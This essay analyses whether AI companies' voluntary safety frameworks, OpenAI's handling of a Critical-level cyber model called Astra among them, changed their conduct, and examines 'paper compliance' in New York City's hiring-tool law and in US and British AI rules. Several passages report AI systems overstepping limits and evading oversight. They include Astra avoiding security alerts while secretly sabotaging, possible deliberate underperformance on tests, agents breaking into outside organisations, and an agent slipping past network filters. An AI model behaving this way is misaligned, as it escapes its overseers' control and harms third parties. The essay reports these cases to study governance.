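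A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 summarised the required response as halting further development, which is accurate but leaves out a condition. OpenAI must "halt further development" only until it has "specified" safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. A company can specify a standard by writing it down, so the halt could last anywhere from a few hours to several months.

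The framework's separate requirement for safeguards during development is more demanding, and it also covers models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level. But OpenAI had not published a Critical standard. The framework's examples of safeguards and its list of required security practices are for High, the level below. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but sixteen months later it had a Critical model and had not changed the text.

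The original rule was stricter about release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* allowed the company to deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below with its safeguards in place, and to develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. OpenAI would therefore have had to show that its safeguards brought Astra down two levels. The second version dropped this method as "flawed" and assesses each safeguard separately. OpenAI had a fair reason for this, because a model that refuses every question in a test may still help somebody who knows how to get around the refusals. But the change also means that no score can now block a release.

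### From the warning to the release

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day, naming the framework, and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, and began releasing it on 3 September, 27 days after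 the first warning.

OpenAI deserves some credit for the designation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, working without expert hints, took 29 hours to build an attack that broke out of a browser's protections. That browser lacked some of its normal defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. But Irregular, the outside security company that also tested Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold refers to "many hardened" systems, so OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short. It made the designation anyway, whereas in February it had read an unclear clause in its own favour.

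The restrictions at release were real, but by one measure not much tighter than before. In OpenAI's tests of defensive security work, Astra with ordinary access completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit. With Daybreak Blue, the programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was only at the High level, were 5% and 90%. OpenAI did delay the wider programme for Astra by starting with a small group of testers. It made a bigger change by extending its internal monitoring of Astra to customers' use of the model.

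Whether all this satisfied the halt clause is "untestable" from outside. On the public record, OpenAI never completely halted Astra's development. It did not mention the instruction to halt in any of its three announcements, and it did not call the security measures it listed on 7 August a Critical standard.

The judgement that the safeguards were sufficient is also open to question. The framework requires the safety case to hold even if the model can undermine its safeguards. In the system card, OpenAI reports that Astra, when told to commit sabotage secretly, sometimes avoided the kind of alert that summons the security team. OpenAI also accepts that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra deliberately doing badly on a test. It responds that Astra did most of this only when instructed, and that monitors that see the model's actions as well as its reasoning do much better. OpenAI's leadership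 found that good enough, based on an unpublished recommendation from its advisory group.

### How much of this the framework caused

The Astra slowdown does well on citation because OpenAI named the framework on the first day, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the slowdown as required by the framework.

The decision also burdened OpenAI, which wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by whatever it monitors. Outsiders can't tell how long the release was delayed, because OpenAI hadn't announced a date.

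The timing gives much less support to the view that the framework caused the pause. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Axios reports that OpenAI staff at a security conference were already describing a slowdown in the days before the announcement about Astra. One of them, Michael Dalton, said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". So at least part of the slowdown began before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's accounts also shifted a little. On 18 August it gave both the attack and Astra as the background to the pause, whereas *Path to Astra* describes the two weeks as following the attack.

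The best evidence on the last test comes from the August announcement. After the attack, OpenAI required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August it extended the requirement, for Astra alone, to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI was responding to the same recent embarrassment in both cases, but it treated Astra more strictly once the model might have crossed the threshold. The extra requirement is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the framework added.

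This could still overestimate the framework's effect, because engineers who have just watched a model break into a browser might well want to monitor it closely whether or not a document tells them to. But under the framework, somebody did have to answer a specific question about Astra by a set point. The attack seems to have caused most of the August pause, and the framework some of the extra protection around Astra.

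### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's decision in May 2025 is better evidence that a document can change what a company does. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, citing its Responsible Scaling Policy. These protections include tighter security for the model's weights and filters against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, so the decision had drawbacks. There had been no scandal like the one at Hugging Face, and neither California's law nor the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied yet.

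Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was over the threshold, and under its policy at the time, that doubt was enough to require ASL-3 protections. Without that clause, Anthropic could have reasonably cited the lack of proof that the model was dangerous as a reason to release it with ordinary protections. On the same day, Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, without the ASL-3 protections. If the company had been acting out of general caution, it might have applied them to both models.

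There are two reasons to be careful about crediting Anthropic's framework with the decision. Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before applying it, which made the rule easier to follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also took similar precautions against biological risks that year. They had frameworks too, so this could mean that frameworks work, or that any worried developer would have done the same.

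### The pauses of 2026 and the shelved release

The next four decisions cost more, and no law is known to have compelled any of them.

| Decision | What the company stopped | What came just before | Did its policy require this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest run for longer | The attack on Hugging Face and the first warning about Astra | Partly, for Astra |
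| Anthropic, announced 31 August | External cyber evaluations and some riskier training environments, the latter for several weeks | Its disclosure that its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Apparently not |
| OpenAI, late September | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got past network filters and contacted an outside chatbot | Arguably, if its safeguards were no longer sufficient |
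| OpenAI, late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Probably, if its safeguards could not make up for this |

Anthropic described its pause in its own post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Press Trust of India reported what triggered OpenAI's September pause. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

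Anthropic's pause is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a policy's wording decides what a company does. In February, Anthropic dropped its general pause commitment and kept only narrow duties to delay that depend on competitors. In mid-August it was still arguing that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if developers followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It then paused some training anyway, so a company can evidently pause without having committed to do so.

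Anthropic's pause doesn't show that the old commitment was redundant. The company stopped some environments for some weeks, which is far less than the original policy required of a company with a model it couldn't protect. The pause also came after break-ins, while the commitment was supposed to work before anything went wrong. And Anthropic had spent more than two years preparing to pause, so some of the people and procedures that made a quick stop possible may have existed because of the clause it deleted. A document can still have effects after a company removes it, and outsiders can't measure them.

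OpenAI's September pause has a similar explanation. An agent had just escaped a control that OpenAI had strengthened after the previous escape, and several attorneys general were already demanding answers. The company seems very unlikely to have carried on as normal, whatever its framework required.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's framework caused the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had finished the model and planned to sell it within weeks, and in November it cited its safety standards but no particular clause. It could have cited the rule that a model at the Critical level needs adequate safeguards against its own unauthorised actions before release. But a model that acts outside its instructions is also a bad product, and business customers would have been the first to suffer. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so it lost only the income from an improvement.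 The decision was probably right, but commercial and legal caution might have been enough to produce it.

### The case for voluntary commitments

People who defend voluntary commitments can accept most of this and still argue that the four tests measure the wrong thing. They think a framework is useful mainly because it prepares people to make a good decision quickly, even if it never forces a reluctant company to stop.

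The Astra record gives this some support. OpenAI had been publishing thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities since December 2023. By August 2026 it had a definition to test against and an advisory group to judge the results. It went from an internal conclusion to a public warning in about a day. OpenAI says the framework had already guided it in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level in biology. A company that had to set a threshold after seeing the results would have been slower and more tempted to set it just above them.

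Published commitments also set expectations. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* could report that Astra had triggered safeguards that OpenAI's own protocol required, and outside critics could complain that the Critical standard was missing. Silence would have embarrassed OpenAI more than a company with no framework. Commitments also supply text for later laws. California's legislators built Senate Bill 53 around the kind of framework several developers had already invented, and they might have struggled to write such a duty from scratch.

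The argument about laws is the strongest because laws based on these frameworks already exist, although they have the same gaps. The argument about expectations is reasonable but fragile. Anthropic lowered expectations of itself in February by publishing a new version of its framework, and OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise its own, just as its models were reaching the framework's highest thresholds.

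OpenAI's record is most mixed on preparation. It was ready to recognise a Critical model, but it had not published the standard it would need once it had one. In August it also admitted that its monitoring had not covered all training runs that used tools. It began closing that gap within weeks of the attack, when the framework had already been in place for more than two and a half years. Preparing staff may be the main benefit of a voluntary commitment, but much of the preparation here came from the accident.

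These decisions suggest that a framework can help a company that already wants to be careful, by telling its staff when to act and what to do first. They are much weaker evidence that a framework can stop a company that wants to go ahead. The activation of ASL-3 comes closest to showing that, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether anyone there argued for releasing Opus 4 without it.

Better evidence would be a dated record of a disagreement, such as one showing that leadership had set a launch date, someone recommended against it and cited a clause, and the launch was then delayed. OpenAI may have such records for the two delays its safety committee formally requested, but the public doesn't know whether the committee relied on the framework in requesting them.

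## Cases where completing the paperwork replaced governing the system

A voluntary framework can fail because nobody can make the company follow it. A law with mandatory wording, a named enforcer and a daily fine can also fail if people can meet every requirement without changing how they use the technology. In this kind of failure, called *paper compliance*, an organisation produces the documents a rule requires but doesn't change the conduct the rule was meant to change. This can happen without anyone lying, because the documents may be accurate and the rule may require nothing more.

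### Why paperwork drifts away from the work

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organisations adopt offices, policies and procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. A hospital, for example, can show that doctors treated every patient by accepted methods. Recovery figures might embarrass it, so it has a reason not to collect them. Meyer and Rowan called this separation of formal structure from actual work *decoupling*. At an AI company, a review board might receive a completed risk form for every model, but the forms would have no effect on the launch because the product team fixes the date before anyone fills them in.

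Meyer and Rowan expected decoupled organisations to avoid inspection, since an inspector might notice the gap between their formal rules and their actual work. They observed that outsiders often avoid inspecting too. But they didn't regard this as fraud. Staff who believe in their organisation often work hard, informally, to make things turn out well. The engineers at the imaginary AI company may be very careful, but an outsider can't learn that from the forms.

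Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how courts treat such paperwork. American civil rights law forbids discrimination but is vague about what employers must do to prevent it, so employers created written policies and complaint offices. Suppose an employee sues over harassment and the employer points to its complaint office. If the judge treats the office's existence as proof of reasonable care, without asking whether it has ever upheld a complaint, the employer wins whether or not the office works. Edelman called this *symbolic compliance*. She and her colleagues examined more than 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures without checking whether they worked. In *Working Law* (2016), she argued that employers thus help shape the meaning of the law that governs them.

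Decoupling explains how an organisation can have a policy that its staff ignore, and Edelman's work explains why the law may not correct this. A court could one day accept an AI developer's published framework as evidence of compliance without checking whether staff follow it. That is a reason to look closely at thin compliance documents, such as the one Anthropic keeps separate from its fuller voluntary policy.

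### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants and candidates for promotion. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law forbids an employer to use such a tool without a bias audit from the past year, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The department enforces the law with fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that lasted a year could cost up to $547,500.

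This rule passes the tests of wording because it specifies who is bound, what is prohibited, the deadline, the required evidence and the penalty. It also requires the auditor to be independent of the employer. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it picks 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the *impact ratio* for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing a ratio of 0.7, or even 0.2. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that the city's guidance confirms employers need not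 act on the results, although other discrimination laws still apply. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as disability law, requires one.

#### Who decides whether a tool is covered

The law applies only if the software "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

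Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring CVs. One automatically rejects everybody who scores below 60, so the law requires an audit. The other counts the score for 30% of the decision, experience for 30% and an interview for 40%, and never lets the score override the other two. This second employer doesn't need an audit, although the program may be just as biased. Only the employer knows the weights, and managers may not follow them. The law provides no formal way to challenge the employer's conclusion that it isn't covered.

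In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Among 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 published audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice.

These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer without an audit may not use such software, may use it in a way that falls outside the definition, may have sent its notices by email, or may be ignoring the law. The study's term for this is *null compliance*, which means that outsiders can't tell a violation from a case in which the rule doesn't apply. The sample also came largely from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the whole city. Still, 23 of the 26 employers that answered the researchers'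 questions said the law didn't apply to them.

Publication grew slowly. By early November 2024, 16 months after enforcement began, Gerchick et al. (2025) knew of only 44 public audit reports.

The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors in a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Declining may be rational, because a bad ratio could help an applicant win a discrimination case, while an employer that publishes nothing may never hear from the city.

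One employer told the researchers that, to comply with the law, it doesn't use these tools for jobs in New York City, though it uses them elsewhere. The law clearly changed what this employer did, but an outsider would find no audit, just as with an employer that ignored the law. It is also unclear whether applicants benefited, since nobody has to publish the biases of the human recruiters who replaced the software.

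#### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years and called enforcement "ineffective". City staff had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These included problems with the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the people who did them and the way employers had posted the results. These are auditors' findings, not court rulings, but the gap between one and 17 is hard to explain by differences of judgement. City staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

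The 32 companies came from outside researchers' lists of employers with published audits. The review therefore left out any company that had not published an audit, no matter how many applicants its software rejected.

The city otherwise relied on complaints, and few arrived. When the auditors tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Applicants also can't easily complain about software they haven't been told about. The department's reply that it saw no evidence of widespread violations therefore meant little, because the department had hardly any way of receiving such evidence.

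The department had some excuse. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time told a City Council committee that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described its method as an "education-first approach", which is a reasonable way to start with a new and confusing law, but it was still the main method two years later.

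*Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it may do so. The Comptroller's view seems more plausible, at least for published audits, since the city had already reviewed 32 of them based on other people's research.

#### What the city has done since

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, track the dates of annual audits and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to examine why complaints were so rare, to set up a way of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells help with these audits, expect stricter enforcement, and DLA Piper gives its clients a similar warning.

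The department has changed a lot in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor plans to add 71 positions to a staff of about 450. A new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists will help build cases, which partly supplies the expertise Mayuga said was missing. In September, DoorDash agreed to a $131.5 million settlement over delivery workers' pay, so the department can evidently pursue a large company when it chooses to.

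On 1 October the department and two other city agencies also declared that nobody can escape responsibility for breaking a law by blaming an algorithm, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). On 20 October the department proposed a rule to the same effect for consumer protection. These measures help against an employer that admits the law applies but blames its software supplier, though, as the two articles describe them, not against one that has decided its tool isn't covered. WilmerHale advises companies to list their hiring tools, but the cases it describes, against DoorDash and another delivery company, are about pay.

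### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

The federal government has set stricter terms for its own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. This might include software that decides which benefit claims to refuse. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who run it, ensure that a human can step in, and give people a way to appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

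Unlike Local Law 144, this rule covers what happens after the assessment. An agency that files an excellent impact assessment but gives people no way to appeal still violates it. The duty to stop also makes compliance appear to be a condition of using the system.

However, the agency mostly decides for itself when the rules apply. It decides whether an output is a "principal basis" for a decision, a test much like the one New York employers apply to themselves. The memorandum lists uses that count as high-impact by default, but an agency can conclude that a particular system on the list doesn't qualify. Its chief AI officer can also waive a required practice for a system if following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. These are good conditions because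 they leave a record, but the officer works for the agency and is also responsible for promoting its use of AI.

The deadline has moved as well. The Biden administration's memorandum of March 2024 told agencies to adopt a similar set of practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using the systems, and it allowed extensions. M-25-21 replaced it and set a deadline 16 months after the first. A system that wasn't ready in December 2024 could have stayed in use well into 2026 without breaking either rule.

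The inventories of AI uses that agencies publish each year are the best place for an outsider to test the rule. The number of systems marked "compliant" is the least useful figure in them. Comparing two years is more useful because it can show which systems an agency changed, stopped or reclassified. If an agency listed 50 high-impact systems one year and 20 the next, it may have withdrawn 30 risky tools, or it may have decided that 30 tools were never high-impact. Only the entries for each system would show which. An agency that reported 50 systems, full compliance, no waivers and no withdrawals might be very well run, but a reader should want to see a few of its test reports.

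### The British transparency register

Under the British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public body fills in a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. The record explains what the tool does, why the body uses it, who is responsible for it and how people supervise it. The government publishes the record online. The standard has been mandatory for central government departments since February 2024.

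"Mandatory" here means that government policy requires departments to file. No statute penalises a department for not filing, and a department may go on using a tool that has no record. In November 2024 the *Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered a system since the requirement took effect. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress and reported that the register held 33 records by January 2025, though it has grown since. This is another case of null compliance, with the state as the regulated party. Thirty-three was a small number for a government that uses algorithms in welfare, tax and immigration, but nobody could say how many records were missing because there was no complete list of tools.

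The standard may still be worth having because it is cheap and a record gives a journalist or a member of parliament the name of a tool and of someone to ask about it. Bad publicity in 2024 may also have led departments to file records. But a record doesn't limit what the tool may do, so a department could disclose an unfair system fully and accurately and keep running it.

### Four signs of paper compliance

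The same four questions apply to any rule that works through documents.

| Question | Local Law 144 | M-25-21 | British standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the rule applies? | The employer | The agency | The department |
| What must happen after the filing? | A new audit each year, but no response to a bad result | Monitoring, human oversight and appeals | Updates to the record |
| Who reads the filings? | City staff, who found one problem at 32 companies | The agency's AI officer and the budget office | The team that publishes them, and anyone interested |
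| Who can stop a use? | The city can fine an employer that has no audit, but not for a biased tool | The agency itself | Nobody, under the standard |

Letting regulated parties decide for themselves whether a rule applies can sometimes work. Taxpayers calculate what they owe, and the system works tolerably well because the tax authority receives wage records from employers and checks some returns. New York City has no comparable record of who uses hiring software. California's law on frontier AI gives developers less room to decide whether it applies to them, because coverage depends on computing power and revenue, which are easier to check than the weight a manager gives to a score.

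A duty that ends with the filing is a bad sign. An airline's list of equipment that is allowed to be broken during a flight is also a document, but the crew has to apply it before every takeoff. Local Law 144 requires nothing comparable between yearly audits.

Unread filings are harder to spot from outside, and officials may present the number of filings as an achievement. In 2026 state auditors criticised New York City's oversight of the AI its agencies use, partly because the city relies on those agencies to report their tools. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) quotes a city spokesperson who replied that the latest annual report had "a record number of algorithmic tools documented". More complete records are an improvement, but the number doesn't show whether anybody read an entry and asked for a change. The annual audits that Illinois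 will require of AI developers from 2028 could also go unread if nobody has the job of reading them.

A rule that has never ended the use of a system may still have deterred people from starting, as it did with the employer that kept its hiring software out of New York. It also helps to look for smaller effects, such as a delayed launch or a tool that its supplier had to retrain. If a rule has covered hundreds of systems for several years and nobody can name one such change, it is probably producing only documents.

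### Records that become useful later

Defenders of transparency rules argue that even if nobody enforces them at first, the records make enforcement possible later. Under Local Law 144, for example, the Comptroller's auditors could find 17 potential problems only because employers had published their audits. If the audits had been private, the city's claim to have found only one problem might have stood. The finding led the department to promise better reviews, although it declined to investigate all 17.

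The legal consequences of an audit result can also change. In December 2025 New York State amended its Human Rights Law to state expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. National Law Review notes that an employer now runs a clearer risk if it keeps using a tool after an audit has shown a low ratio. The employer would have to show that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory method would do. New York's mayor has proposed the POWER Act, which would let individuals and nonprofits sue over a wide range of unlawful business practices. If it passes and courts apply it to hiring, applicants might no longer have to wait for the city to act.

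This is a good argument for keeping records, but it depends on the records being honest and complete. The prospect of later enforcement gives employers a reason not to create such records. The employers with the worst results have the most to lose from publishing. Some had paid for audits and kept them private before the state changed its law.

Two amendments would make the New York records more useful. The first would require every large employer hiring in the city to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool in a central register. Failing to file would then be a violation, as would filing a false statement. Firms that use no covered tool would have little to file, perhaps one page a year.

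The second amendment would require employers to act on a bad result. An employer whose tool scored below 0.8 might have 60 days to justify it, fix it or stop using it. That threshold is crude, especially with small numbers. If a tool picks four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.75, and picking one more woman would raise it to 1. A low ratio should therefore require the employer to explain the result to the city, and the city should be able to suspend the tool if the explanation is poor.
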